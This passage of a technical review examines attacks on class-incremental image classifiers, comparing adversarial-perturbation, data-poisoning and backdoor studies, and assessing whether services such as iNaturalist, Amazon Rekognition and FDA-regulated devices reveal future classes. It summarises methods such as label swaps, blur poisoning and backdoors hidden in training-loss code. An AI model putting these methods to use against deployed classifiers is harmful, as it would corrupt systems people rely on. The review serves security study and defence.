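For SAE, the later-stage estimates average about 36 percent over the two datasets, close to the published 35.45. MI-FGSM's success rate dropped sharply on ImageNet-100, where the attack almost always worked on f_1 but succeeded only about one time in eight at later stages.

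With Replay and iCaRL, SAE's success became less stable once the learner had learned more than about 70 classes. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fixed memory for old examples, which preserves less about each class as the number of classes grows.

They also tried five stages of 20 classes, and a first stage of 50 classes followed by five of ten, and report an average SASR of 76.89 percent. This figure may be higher partly because, with only five or six stages, the model that the attacker already holds counts for a fifth or a sixth of the average instead of a tenth.

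### What the names and the old weights are each worth

MI-FGSM uses f_1 but no class names other than the target class's. UnivIntruder's attacker has the class names but no version of the target model, and Liu and colleagues do not mention changing this. Comparing both with SAE therefore gives a rough idea of what each kind of knowledge adds.

On CIFAR-100, adding the class names, CLIP and the public images raises SASR by 28 points for an attacker who already has f_1, while adding f_1 raises it by 18 points for an attacker who already has the other three. In untargeted attacks, by contrast, the class names add almost nothing.

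UnivIntruder's score of 2.11 percent on ImageNet-100 seems to show the opposite, but it is below chance. A model that answered at random would hit the target 10 percent of the time at stage 1, 5 percent at stage 2 and so on down to 1 percent at stage 10, an average of 2.9 percent. In their own tests, Xu and colleagues reported 83.39 percent against a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with "hen" as the target and the same perturbation limit. Even for "labrador retriever", the hardest of the five ImageNet targets they list, the rate against ResNets was 38.8 percent. Continual learners train on less data and may use different features, but a result below chance looks more like a failed run than a measurement of how much class names help an attacker.

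The value of f_1 also varies with the learner. On CIFAR-100, SAE beat UnivIntruder by these margins:

| Learner | UnivIntruder, percent | SAE, percent | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 32.43 | 36.49 | 4 |
| Replay | 31.23 | 37.56 | 6 |
| BiC | 33.62 | 53.14 | 20 |
| DER | 40.23 | 63.07 | 23 |
| PodNet | 42.20 | 85.30 | 43 |

PodNet distils the network's intermediate features as well as its final outputs, so the intermediate features of later versions should stay closer to those of f_1. If DER here is the expanding network, it keeps the whole of the old feature extractor. Old weights seem to be most useful for attacking learners that do the most to preserve them, though five learners are too few to establish this, and iCaRL also uses distillation. PodNet also raises SAE's overall result on ImageNet-100 considerably, since SAE scored 83.89 percent against PodNet and averaged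 22.94 percent against the other eight.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of any one component, because each changes several. SAE adds the names, CLIP, the public images, the random transformations and the filter to MI-FGSM. CLIP learned from billions of captioned pictures, so some of the gain may come from its features rather than the list of names. SAE adds f_1 to UnivIntruder, but it also adds the filter and the averaging of names.

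Liu and colleagues' own ablation on CIFAR-100 is a tighter comparison. With only f_1's gradients, the SASR was 21.64 percent, the same as for MI-FGSM. Adding the CLIP loss raised it by 21.18 points, and adding filtering and random transformations as well brought it to 50.07 percent. Without CLIP, filtering and transformations added only 1.49 points. But the ablation adds the class names and CLIP together, and no version of the attack removes only the future names.

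For that test, the attacker would run SAE once with the ten class names f_1 knows, once with the full list, and once with the ten plus 90 wrong guesses. If all three scored near 50 percent, knowing the future classes would not help here, and the attacker could get the ten names still needed from f_1 itself. Liu, Liu and colleagues have published code for SAE, its six baselines and all nine learners, so anyone with the two datasets could run the test.

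### Target classes, visibility and defences

The choice of target affects success as much as anything the attacker knows. Liu and colleagues write that the average SASR exceeds 50 percent for all ten targets on CIFAR-100, but in their table 50 percent is the average over the ten, and five targets fall below it: snake (39.20), road (37.12), rabbit (28.03), shrew (25.92) and cloud (18.22). The highest rates were for bicycle (87.20) and skyscraper (77.37). Results for a single target can also vary widely with the learner. For "palm tree", SAE scored 99.46 percent against WA, which uses Zhao and colleagues' correction of the last layer, and 13.52 percent against iCaRL.

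Liu and colleagues attribute the weak targets to confusing features and to the learner's decline on those classes, not to a shortcoming of the attack. Xu and colleagues' results are evidence against this, at least for roads. They attacked fixed CIFAR-100 models, where forgetting could not be a factor, and their success rate against ResNets was 95.3 percent for "bicycle" and 14.6 percent for "road". They suggest that some classes depend on colours or broad patterns that a small perturbation can't easily imitate. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports a compatible result for targeted attacks in general, finding that the distortion needed for a given success rate depends on the target class.

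The perturbation is also large. Each pixel can change by up to 32/255 of the full brightness range, twice the 16/255 limit that Wang, Ge and colleagues describe as common practice. Liu and colleagues say people can't see the change. Xu and colleagues asked ten volunteers with expertise in the field to judge images made with UnivIntruder, and concluded that perturbations at 32/255 were "largely perceptible", although the volunteers called only 32.7 percent of the images abnormal. At 16/255, the volunteers judged the perturbation invisible in 64.5 percent of images. Lowering the limit to 16/255 also reduced SAE's SASR for "skyscraper" from 77.37 to 54.15 percent. The SASR for harder targets is probably well below 54.15 percent at this limit, since "skyscraper" was the second-easiest target.

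The tests of defences also use "skyscraper", but with only two learners, iCaRL and Foster. Foster expands the network and then compresses it. Without a defence, SAE's SASR was 70.97 percent against iCaRL and 62.35 percent against Foster, and accuracy on clean images was 75.28 percent for iCaRL and 71.15 percent for Foster. The table shows by how many percentage points each defence reduced these figures.

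| Defence | SASR cut, iCaRL | Accuracy lost, iCaRL | SASR cut, Foster | Accuracy lost, Foster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 30 | 14 | 11 | 13 |
| Random smoothing | 10 | 28 | 20 | 40 |
| Input transformations | 18 | 37 | 24 | 38 |
| Feature denoising | 6 | 23 | 4 | 28 |

The SASR still averages 51.30 percent under the four defences. Adversarial training offers the best trade-off between protection and accuracy, while feature denoising lowers accuracy a lot and barely affects the attack.

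Adversarial training helped fixed models more. Xu and colleagues found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models held UnivIntruder's success rate to about 15 to 30 percent, compared with an average of 96.51 percent for undefended models. The developers of the defended models had all the classes at once, and some used millions of extra images, whereas a continual learner has few images from earlier stages.

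### Why untargeted attacks last longer

Liu and colleagues say that existing attacks often fail after an update, while Kim and Lee report that attacks made with a model's first version still work after nine updates. For iCaRL on CIFAR-100, Kim and Lee's PGD attack succeeded on 70 percent of the images they counted, while MI-FGSM had an SASR of 17.94 percent in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments measure different things, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other.

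Most of the gap probably comes from the attacks' different goals. If an attacker perturbs a picture of a rabbit so that f_1 calls it a bicycle, and after several updates f_10 calls it a motorcycle, Kim and Lee would count that as a success and Liu and colleagues as a failure. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) describes targeted attacks as "strictly more difficult", and the difference grows with the number of classes. By stage 10, an untargeted attacker can succeed with any of 99 wrong answers, while a targeted attacker still needs one particular answer. Liu and colleagues leave untargeted attacks out of their study because, they say, a large enough perturbation misleads these learners anyway, a point on which the two papers agree.

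Forgetting also helps an untargeted attack, because images from the classes a learner has partly forgotten are easier to get misclassified. But it hinders a targeted attack toward an old class such as "bicycle", because the learner becomes less likely to give that answer at all.

Liu and colleagues allow their targeted attack changes four times as large as Kim and Lee's 8/255, so the perturbation limit can't explain the fading. A smaller limit would probably make targeted attacks fade faster. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that most targeted attacks transferred almost 0 percent of the time at 4/255. They also warn that an untargeted attack at 16/255 may succeed by spoiling the picture, without finding a weakness that the two models share.

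SAE is also handicapped by using one perturbation for every image. Kim and Lee's attacker computes a new one for each image and can exploit whatever boundary that image lies near, while a universal perturbation has to move images of rabbits, trains and clouds into the same class. Its advantage is that the attacker can prepare it once and add it later to images that didn't exist at the time. It is hard to say how much using a single perturbation contributes to the fading. MI-FGSM also faded badly, and it normally makes a separate perturbation for each image, but Liu and colleagues don't say whether they ran it that way.

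One experiment could separate these explanations. It would start from the same f_1, with the same learners and an 8/255 limit, and produce four sets of images by running targeted and untargeted attacks, each with a separate perturbation for every image and with a single perturbation shared by all images. At every later stage, it would record how often the model misclassifies the images and how often it predicts the target class.

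## Poisoning attacks that need to know a future class

The names of future classes matter more in poisoning than in attacks on a model's inputs, which either don't use the names or treat them as wrong answers to steer away from. An attacker who controls the training data for one stage can try to make the learner perform poorly on a class that will be added later, but to do that the attacker has to know what the class will be.

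Kluss and Bunzel call data altered in this way a learning blocker. Their example is a cancer detector whose owner adds new types of cancer as researchers discover them. An attacker tampers with the data for one stage so that the detector later fails to learn another type. The attacker can't target a cancer that hasn't been discovered, so the example works only if the owner has already collected data for the later stage. A malicious employee, or anyone else with access to the database, could then see which types will be added.

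### Swapping labels or images

In Kluss and Bunzel's experiments, the learner is taught one digit per stage, from 0 to 9. Their label-exchange attack changes every label in the stage for 2 to "9", so the learner associates "9" with pictures of 2s. When the real 9s arrive seven stages later, the learner's protection against forgetting helps preserve the wrong association. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the model or knowledge of how the owner trains it.

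The full-tensor-exchange attack keeps the label "2" but replaces the pictures with pictures of 9s. The attacker has to know what the future class looks like, but not what the owner will call it. In label exchange, the attacker must use the exact label that the owner will use later, but doesn't need to know what the class looks like. If the owner numbers classes as they arrive, the attacker has to know or guess which number "pedestrian" will get, as well as know that the class is coming.

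Both swaps are conspicuous. After a label exchange, the data contain no 2s labelled as 2s, and the label "9" appears seven stages early. Kluss and Bunzel needed several attempts to get the attack past the sorting and checks in the Avalanche library. An owner who compares incoming labels with a plan would probably notice the swap too.

### Small changes made with a copy of the model

Kluss and Bunzel's other four attacks use PGD to make small changes to training images, with a copy of the model as the surrogate. The attraction attacks move images towards a class from another stage, and the repulsion attacks move them away from it. Each comes in two versions, which differ in whose images the attacker alters.

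In the coincident version, the attacker alters the images of the victim class itself. If the victim class is 9, the attacker trains the copy on the 9s and then alters them relative to the label "8", which the model has already learned. This requires no information about future classes.

In the previous version, the attacker alters the 8s and leaves the 9s clean, hoping the model will still learn the 9s badly. To compute the changes, the attacker trains the copy first on the 8s and then on the 9s. The attacker therefore needs images of the future class as well as its label, although Kluss and Bunzel's threat model requires only the data for one stage and one label from another.

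### What the attacks achieved

Kluss and Bunzel tested the two swaps on MNIST against iCaRL, and all six attacks on CIFAR-10 against iCaRL, ER-ACE and dynamically expandable representation. They ran every combination ten times with the attack and ten times without, about 4,500 runs in all.

On MNIST, label exchange lowered the victim digit's accuracy in all 36 pairs of stages tested, by up to 62 percentage points. The distance between the two stages made no consistent difference, so the attacker needed to know that the 9s would be added, but not at which stage. Full-tensor exchange lowered accuracy by up to 60 points. It worked best when the attacker altered the first stage to harm the last, and weakened as the stages got closer together.

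That last pattern could be due to the digits rather than the distance, because 0 always came first and 9 always came last. Kluss and Bunzel ran out of time to test other class orders.

The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, where the expanding network is dynamically expandable representation.

| Attack | Images or labels altered | Copy of the model | Used from a later stage | Accuracy on the victim class |
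|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label exchange | Labels of an earlier class | No | Label | Down by up to 40 points for the expanding network; large falls for the other two, except on one class |
| Full-tensor exchange | Images of an earlier class | No | Images | Little change or a rise for the expanding network; some falls for the other two |
| Attraction and repulsion, coincident | Images of the victim class | Yes | Nothing | Near zero for all three learners in almost every case |
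| Attraction, preceding | Images of an earlier class | Yes | Label and images | Unchanged for the expanding network; slightly lower in five of eight cases for ER-ACE; higher in five of eight for iCaRL |
| Repulsion, preceding | Images of an earlier class | Yes | Label and images | Mostly unchanged or up to 10 points lower, with a few large rises |

The most damaging attacks in the table are the coincident ones, which use no knowledge of the future. An attacker who controls a class's training images may not need the copied model either. Pawlak and colleagues blurred all the training images in one stage of CIFAR-10, and accuracy on that stage's classes fell from 97.6 to 0.1 percent for a learner that kept 2,000 old images. Using a copy may help by making the changes harder to spot. Kluss and Bunzel say people would have difficulty seeing their changes, and on average they altered fewer than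 half of the 5,000 images in a stage.

Among attacks that rely on knowing a future class, crude swaps work but subtle changes mostly fail, even though the attacker making the subtle changes knows much more, including the model, the training method and the future images. Most of the damage falls on the class whose images the attacker altered. In the repulsion attack, accuracy on that class dropped by as much as 70 percent, while the future class was often unharmed.

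Full-tensor exchange may be more effective on CIFAR-10 than the table shows, because Kluss and Bunzel tested it there only on neighbouring stages. On MNIST, it was least effective at that distance.

They also report accuracy for the victim class but not for the other future classes. If labelling the 2s as "9" harmed the later 7s just as much, the attacker wouldn't need to know anything about the future. That seems unlikely for label exchange, because the false association involves only the label "9". It is harder to rule out for the other attacks.

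### Backdoors for a class the model doesn't have

Pawlak and colleagues measured an attack's effect on a continual learner's ability to learn new data a year before Kluss and Bunzel wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied such attacks. By 2019, researchers working on a related problem had also developed an attack on a future class.

*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) studied backdoors, hidden rules that make a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain mark, called the trigger. The attacker publishes a model that other people will adapt to their own classes. The backdoor points to a class that the published model lacks, and becomes active only if someone later adds that class. In one test, the published model recognised the digits 0 to 4, and the attacker used 45 images of one of the digits from 5 to 9 to prepare a backdoor for it.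 After a new owner retrained the model to recognise 5 to 9, it classified 96.6 percent of images with the trigger as that digit. When the attacker had only one image of the future class, the attack succeeded 46.6 percent of the time on average.

This attacker has to know the future class well enough to collect pictures of it, but doesn't need to know when it will be added. Yao and colleagues suggest "speculative" backdoors, which target a class that might become valuable months or years later. A wrong guess carries little risk, because testing the published model on its existing classes can't reveal the backdoor.

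The result may not carry over to continual learners. The new owner in the digit test retrained only the last of the model's four layers, and retraining more layers was the only defence that worked. Most class-incremental methods keep updating the whole network. Dynamically expandable representation, which freezes its old feature extractors, is closer to the test setup.

### Attackers who can't see ahead

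Pawlak and colleagues' attacker sees only one stage. In the version that did the most harm to later classes, the attacker blurs every image in half of the stage's classes, so that the network learns to tell classes apart by their blur. Applied to the third of five CIFAR-10 stages, this attack lowered final accuracy from 63.9 to 50.2 percent on classes from later stages and from 62.3 to 43.8 percent on classes from earlier stages.

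Those figures are for learning without forgetting (LwF), a method that uses distillation and stores no old images. The harm to later classes didn't appear with every learner:

| Learner, CIFAR-10 | Later classes, no attack (percent) | Later classes, half of stage 3 blurred (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| LwF | 63.9 | 50.2 |
| EWC | 24.0 | 24.9 |
| Plain training with 2,000 stored images | 86.4 | 86.9 |
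| GDumb with 2,000 stored images | 66.7 | 67.1 |

An attacker can therefore damage future classes without knowing what they are, but in these tests this worked only when the learner kept no old images. Label exchange still harmed the victim class in iCaRL and ER-ACE, which do keep old images. This contrast is the best evidence that knowing a future class can help a poisoner, though the two results come from different attacks in different experiments.

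The blurring attack also requires the attacker to blur nearly all the images in the chosen classes, and it can be detected. Pawlak and colleagues propose a detector that compares the network's activations before and after each stage. At its simplest setting, the detector caught 60 percent of the stages with half their classes blurred and 80 percent of those with every class blurred.

Backdoors can affect later classes even in learners that use replay. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, also gave their attacker only the current stage's data. The attacker added copies of 5 percent of the images, each with a small checkerboard in the corner and a false label. One learner they tested replays artificial images made by a second network that imitates the old data. When they poisoned its first task, accuracy on images with the checkerboard fell to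 nearly zero in every later task. When they poisoned the last task instead, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by only about 30 percent.

A separate test on the digits showed how the backdoor spread. The attacker poisoned only the 0s and 1s, but the second network began to produce 2s and 3s with the checkerboard on them. Because the same mark works on any image, the attacker doesn't need to know which classes will follow.

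In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) planted three older kinds of backdoor in the first of five tasks and found that their success rates fell as the model learned the other four, averaging 73 to 75 percent with LwF. They propose two backdoors that last longer. In the blind version, the attacker hides malicious code in the program that computes the training loss, without seeing the data. That code runs at every stage, so the attacker doesn't need to predict what any stage will contain. In the latent version, the attacker controls the training of one task and ties the backdoor to weights that later training tends not to change. Across 36 combinations of learner, network and dataset, the latent backdoor succeeded on 82 to 95 percent of images with the trigger.

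Neither attacker needs the class schedule, because each chooses the answer the trigger will produce when planting the backdoor. But Guo and colleagues appear to have used the easier, task-incremental test, since their EWC learner scored about 100 percent on clean digits, far more than EWC achieves in class-incremental learning. It is therefore less certain how long these backdoors last when a model must tell all its classes apart.

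*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) also assumes an attacker who knows the current model and data but has no access to future tasks. Hu and Duan study learners that penalise changes to their weights. They prove that if the attacker can shift the data in a fixed share of all tasks, in some cases no choice of penalty guarantees that the model's excess error will shrink to zero. If the attacker can reach only a fixed number of tasks, however many follow, a defence that compares consecutive updates restores the guarantee. These results can't show what an attacker would gain from knowing the class schedule, because the proof that defence can fail assumes that every task draws its data from the same distribution.

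### Poisoning with other people's images

Perla, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-box Poison Attacks?*, targeted the stored examples of learners trained on CIFAR-100 in ten stages. The attacker has none of the owner's images and sees only the learner's final labels, without interactive access. For each stage, the attacker trains a surrogate on ImageNet classes relevant to that stage's classes and uses it to make the poisoned images.

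The attacker therefore has to know roughly what each stage contains, but could find this out when the stage arrives. Perla and colleagues didn't test an attacker with a surrogate trained on unrelated classes, so we can't tell whether this knowledge is necessary.

Perla and colleagues report that the target misclassified 22 to 25 percent of the attacker's images when it used WA, the learner that rescales its last layer, and 30 to 62 percent when it used one of the other five learners. These figures include images that the target would have misclassified anyway. The lasting damage was smaller. By their measure of forgetting, the average fall in accuracy across tasks, plain replay lost between 5.5 and 15.2 points, while WA's accuracy rose in all but one of its 20 tests.

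Whether the attacker used the same kind of data as the model's owner made little difference. Against iCaRL, the misclassification rate averaged 53.2 percent with surrogates trained on ImageNet and 53.9 percent with surrogates trained on CIFAR-100.

### When the future class must be known

An attacker who loses access to the training data before a particular class is added needs to know about that class in advance to harm or imitate it. For example, a contractor who labels images of the digit 2 for one stage and then leaves can attack a later class of 9s only by poisoning the 2s.

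An attacker who keeps access doesn't need to know a future class in advance. They can wait for the class to arrive and alter its images, which did far more damage in Kluss and Bunzel's tests than subtle changes made one stage earlier. An attacker who doesn't care which class is affected can instead use a backdoor or, if the learner stores no images, blurring.

The contractor may also be able to guess the future class. If a digit classifier has learned the digits up to 5, the next classes are obvious. Guessing is riskier with label exchange than with Yao and colleagues' backdoor, because label exchange ruins a whole stage of training data even if the guess is wrong, and the owner may notice.

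Even the contractor can attack without the full schedule. Label exchange requires knowing only one label that the owner will add at a later stage, which the contractor can find by removing the model's existing classes from the class list. Knowing the exact stage might help with full-tensor exchange, if its greater effect over longer distances holds for other class orders.

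## Whether class lists and update dates are public

Before the release of f_4, somebody had to tell Dan that it would add the digits 6 and 7. But some owners publish the classes their model knows, the dates of its updates and sometimes the classes they will add next. Others publish none of this, so an attacker has to guess it or work it out from the model's answers.

### Owners who announce their classes

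iNaturalist is a website and app where people share photographs of plants, animals and fungi, and a vision model suggests what each one shows. The model's classes are taxa, mostly species but also some genera and families. When version 2.27 came out on 7 January 2026, a staff member with the screen name loarie (2026), in *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa*, gave the number of taxa (112,613, up from 111,435) and the date on which iNaturalist had exported the training data (16 November 2025). The post also had links to the added taxa. iNaturalist updates the model every month or two. iNaturalist (2026) listed a release with over 1,300 new taxa on 20 May, and iNaturalist reported another in July.

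Someone who saved these posts would have much of the model's class schedule. For the September 2022 model, iNaturalist (2022) linked a complete list of the species added. iNaturalist's *A new Computer Vision Model (v2.5) including 1,454 new taxa* explains that anyone can check a single species in the "About" section of its page. Users have also worked out how to export a nearly complete list through the site's public API.

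The class schedules in the experiments described so far only grow, but iNaturalist also removes and replaces classes. Its September 2022 model had 5,811 taxa that the previous model lacked, of which 4,717 were new choices. Another 907 replaced a broader class with a narrower one, such as a bird genus with a single species, and 187 came from changes in classification, such as a storm petrel's move to another genus. The new model also dropped 1,165 taxa. Most had been renamed or refined, but 31 no longer had enough data, in some cases because users had corrected the identifications. An attacker who wants later models to predict a particular species therefore runs a small risk that the class will be removed.

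iNaturalist's future classes are partly predictable because it publishes its entry requirements. According to iNaturalist's *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?*, a species needs at least 100 photos and 60 observations, where an observation is one user's record of an organism and can include several photos. Anyone can look up a species that the model lacks and see how close it is. A contributor could even speed up its inclusion by uploading photos.

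The forecast won't be exact, because iNaturalist uses at most five photos from each observation and its test photos must show a species that other users have agreed on. Some species with 100 photos and 60 observations are therefore left out. A few wrong names on the list would probably do little harm to an attack like SAE.

An outsider can sometimes find out which classes an update will add by asking. In *New Computer Vision Model (v2.13) with 1,656 new taxa*, loarie (2024) announced in May a model trained on data from 31 March. A user asked in the comments why it lacked *Macrolepiota macilenta*, a recently described mushroom, and was told that iNaturalist had added the name to its site only on 26 April, and that the species would be in version 2.14, for which it had exported the data on 12 May. Dan has the same kind of knowledge, namely the name of a class and the version that will add it.

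The release date was harder to predict. iNaturalist aims for monthly releases, but a problem delayed version 2.14 until August. *We passed 90,000 species in the Computer Vision Model (v2.14)!* reports that this version added 1,773 taxa. Version 2.15 followed on 30 August with 3,079 more, and *Over 3,000 species added to the Computer Vision Model (v2.15)!* attributes the larger increase to the earlier delay. An attacker who planned around a monthly schedule would have been wrong about both releases, even with the right list of species.

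### Labels that customers need

Amazon has a commercial reason to publish its classes, because its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells an image-recognition service called Rekognition. AWS (2021) published a downloadable list of all the objects, scenes and actions that Rekognition can label. It also invited customers to request new labels, but a customer who requests one can't tell from that whether or when Amazon will add it.

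Rekognition also has a moderation model, which labels pictures that a website may want to block. AWS (2024) announced on 1 February that a new version for images added 26 labels and arranged the labels in three tiers instead of two. For customers who moderated video, who switched later, AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* has a table that matches the old labels to the new ones. It also gives the switch date as 13 May 2024, or by 10 June for customers who asked for an extension before the end of April. They could try the new version before then with a special software kit.

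Anyone who read that page before the switch knew which classes the video service would gain and roughly when. Amazon could hardly have kept this from its customers, because they write programs that act on the labels. For example, the top-level label "Explicit Nudity" became "Explicit", so a website filter that looked for the old name would have started letting through pictures it used to block.

As at iNaturalist, the update also changed existing classes. It combined "Drugs" and "Tobacco" into one top-level label and split "Suggestive" into two. An attacker who had prepared a picture to get the label "Tobacco" would have had to aim for "Drugs & Tobacco" after the update. The mapping table would have shown the new label, but knowing it wouldn't have made the old perturbation work. Most people attacking a moderation service, however, would just want a forbidden picture to get no warning label.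 For that, they need to fool the model on the picture's current class, whatever labels Amazon adds elsewhere.

### Changes filed with a regulator

Makers of medical devices in the United States can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve some software changes in advance by submitting an optional predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

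A document that describes what a model will become sounds like a gift to an attacker, but only part of it is meant for the public. In a January 2025 webinar on the previous version of the guidance, FDA officials listed what a device's public decision summary should include:

- a summary of the planned changes
- the testing methods and validation activities
- the performance the device must reach before a change goes ahead
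- how users will hear about changes

Planned dates aren't on the list. The FDA also wants the device's labelling to mention the plan and, after each change, to describe the change and the data supporting it, perhaps with a version history. The public would therefore get an outline of the changes beforehand and more detail afterwards.

These plans are also unlikely to reveal many future classes, because the changes must stay within the device's intended use and, in general, its approved indications (the conditions and patients it is for). The officials gave three kinds of suitable change: better performance from retraining, new sources of input data, and adaptation to a particular group of patients already covered. Their example is a plan for an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The maker may retrain the system to work faster as long as its accuracy stays above a set level,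 and this retraining changes the weights without adding an output.

Kluss and Bunzel's cancer detector, whose owner adds new types of cancer over time, would be a harder case. A detector approved for one cancer would probably need a new application before it could diagnose another. If its approved use already covered a broad group of cancers, the FDA might accept a plan to distinguish more types within that group, and the public summary might then name those types. The FDA doesn't treat its three examples as a complete list, so its decision would depend on the device.

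Outsiders have had trouble finding details of even authorised change control plans. A lawyer quoted in Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* said information about which devices have plans was "a little bit limited". Some details are public. For example, the summary for Apple's feature for detecting irregular heart rhythms describes a list of software modifications. These devices also do not usually learn on their own between releases. Healthcare Dive reported that, as of November 2024, the FDA had authorised change control plans but no adaptive AI devices.

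### What the model's answers reveal

If an owner publishes nothing, an attacker who can query the model may still learn something about an update by sending it the same images before and after. In Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Updates-Leak*, the attacker tries to find out which labels the new training data had. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker sends 100 images to the old version and the same 100 to the new version, and subtracts one set of scores from the other: δ = y_probe − y′_probe. With ten classes, this gives 1,000 differences.
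2. The attacker trains a model of their own on similar data, then makes 10,000 updated copies of it, each with a small batch of extra data whose labels they know. They record the same 1,000 differences for every copy.
3. The attacker trains a network to predict the labels from the differences, and applies it to the differences measured on the target.

After the owner updated the model with a single image, the attack identified the image's label 96 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 68 percent on MNIST, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. The attacker's data and network don't have to match the target's closely either. On a third dataset, which covers places in New York, accuracy fell only from 97 to 89 percent when the attacker's data came from Los Angeles. Using a smaller network than the target's made less than two percent difference.

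A stage of class-incremental learning adds far more than one image. With updates of 100 CIFAR-10 images, Salem and colleagues' attack identified the most frequent label 29 percent of the time, almost three times as often as guessing. The danger may be greater in class-incremental learning, because they drew the images evenly from all ten classes, so the most frequent label might have had 14 images and the runner-up 13. When a digit classifier learns 6 and 7, all the new images belong to those two classes, which should make them much easier to identify.

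The attack relied on conditions that a real attacker might not have. The owner trained only on new data, whereas a learner that uses replay also trains on old examples, which might blur the differences in the model's scores. The largest update had 100 images, while one stage of split CIFAR-100 has 5,000. The attacker also needed the scores for every class, and adding random noise to them cut the accuracy of the single-image attack on CIFAR-10 by 17 percent.

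Salem and colleagues never tested an update that added a class. Both versions of the target had the same output classes, and the attacker's network could only choose among labels it already knew. A new class can be much easier to notice. If the service returns a score for every class, f_3 gives six scores and f_4 gives eight, so the attacker can count the additions without training anything. If it returns only the winning label, the attacker can collect public images of classes likely to be added and submit them after every update. If the service used to label a picture of a 7 as "1" and now labels it "7", the class has been added. This works for a short list of candidates, but checking a million species this way would take a huge number of queries.

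Repeated queries also reveal update dates. An attacker who submits the same images every day and sees the scores change on Tuesday knows that the owner changed something since Monday. The change may not have been a new stage, though, because a change in image preprocessing can alter the scores even if the classes stay the same. Between versions 2.11 and 2.12, for example, iNaturalist changed how it crops and resizes photographs before passing them to the model, which raised accuracy by about two percentage points.

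An attacker who relies on queries has to start at the first stage to learn the order in which classes were added. Someone who starts querying at f_3 can find its six classes but can't tell from the labels alone that 0 and 1 came first. If the updates were announced publicly, a latecomer can get the order from the old announcements.

An attacker cannot find out which classes f_4 will add by querying f_3. The owner may not have chosen them yet, and f_3 has not been trained on them. The attacker can test guesses only after f_4 is released, when the advantage of knowing the classes early is gone.

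The table compares what an outsider can learn from the owners' publications alone.

| Knowledge | iNaturalist | Amazon's moderation service | US medical device with a change control plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes so far | Yes, from species pages | Yes, from the documentation | Often clear from the device's approved use |
| When each class came | Yes, for many classes, from old announcements | Yes for version 7 | Possibly, from the version history |
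| Update dates | Roughly every month or two, with exact dates after release | Announced in advance for video customers | Not on the FDA's list for the public summary |
| Classes to come | Many are predictable from photo counts | Known before video accounts switched | Only if the plan includes any, which is probably rare |

### Classes that owners keep private

Other owners have no customers or contributors who need to see the class list. An office that uses face recognition to open its doors may have one class for each member of staff, but the company has no reason to publish the list or announce when it will add a class. An outsider could find some names on the company's website but would miss others. A police watch list would be even harder to guess. By contrast, anyone can guess many of the classes in the celebrity-recognition system that Li and colleagues attacked, because they are famous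 people.

Some face-recognition systems have no class schedule in the sense used here. Their developers train a network once to turn faces into lists of numbers, and the owner adds a person by storing the numbers for that person's face. Adding people doesn't change the network's weights, so it doesn't create a new stage.

Many malware and fraud detectors only label things harmless or harmful, and those two labels are public. Their owners keep private the finer list of malware families or fraud types the detector has trained on. If those are the model's classes, an attacker may still know about a new class before the owner does. Someone who writes a new kind of malware can expect the security company to add it once enough samples turn up, though they won't know the date or the name the company will choose. An attacker who wants to poison the training data so that the detector learns the new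 family badly could therefore collect samples of it before the owner has any, but would have trouble with an attack that needs its exact label.

An owner may leave class lists and update dates unpublished without trying to hide them. Many models on Hugging Face have no documentation, but an attacker can download them and work out the classes. If a company keeps its model private, the attacker has neither the documentation nor the weights.

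### Whether secrecy helps

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs made the best-known argument against relying on secrecy, which is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Hiding the key makes sense because its owner can replace it if it leaks. The owner of a digit classifier can't replace a leaked class schedule this way. The owner can't change the fact that the model learned 0 and 1 first, and adding 8 and 9 before 6 and 7 just to make the schedule secret again would make little business sense.

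Most of the schedule also leaks in normal use, because customers see the labels and anyone who can query the model can watch for new ones. Hiding the class names would not make Ada's altered 3 any less effective. If an owner tests a defence only against attackers who don't know the schedule, it may fail against one who has read the documentation. It is safer to assume in testing that the attacker knows the schedule, as Kim and Lee do.

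Secrecy also harms honest users. After iNaturalist released version 2.13, one user noticed that the model had started misidentifying many clams on the US Atlantic coast. The user could link the mistakes to the new model because iNaturalist had announced the release. The FDA gives a similar reason for its labelling recommendations, saying that people need to know how a device has changed to keep using it safely.

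Supporters of secrecy can accept nearly all of this and still defend hiding future classes. These are the only part of the schedule that an outsider can't extract from the current model. Hiding them matters most against a poisoner who, like the contractor labelling the 2s, will lose access to the data before the victim class is added. Against such a poisoner, the secret only has to last until the new class is released, because by then the poisoner can no longer use it. Kerckhoffs's objection is weaker against a secret that the owner needs for only a few weeks, as long as the owner has other defences.

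This argument is convincing when the classes are hard to guess and the people who handle the data don't plan the stages. It fails for digits, since anyone can guess that 6 follows 5. It is also weak when the attacker is an insider, who might see the data for future stages even if the company keeps its plan off its website.

iNaturalist would have trouble keeping the secret at all, because its future classes depend on photographs that the public uploads and counts. It does have a protection that a private database lacks. An attacker who wanted to relabel every photo of one species as another would have to do it in front of the people who identify that species, and those people can correct the labels before the next export.

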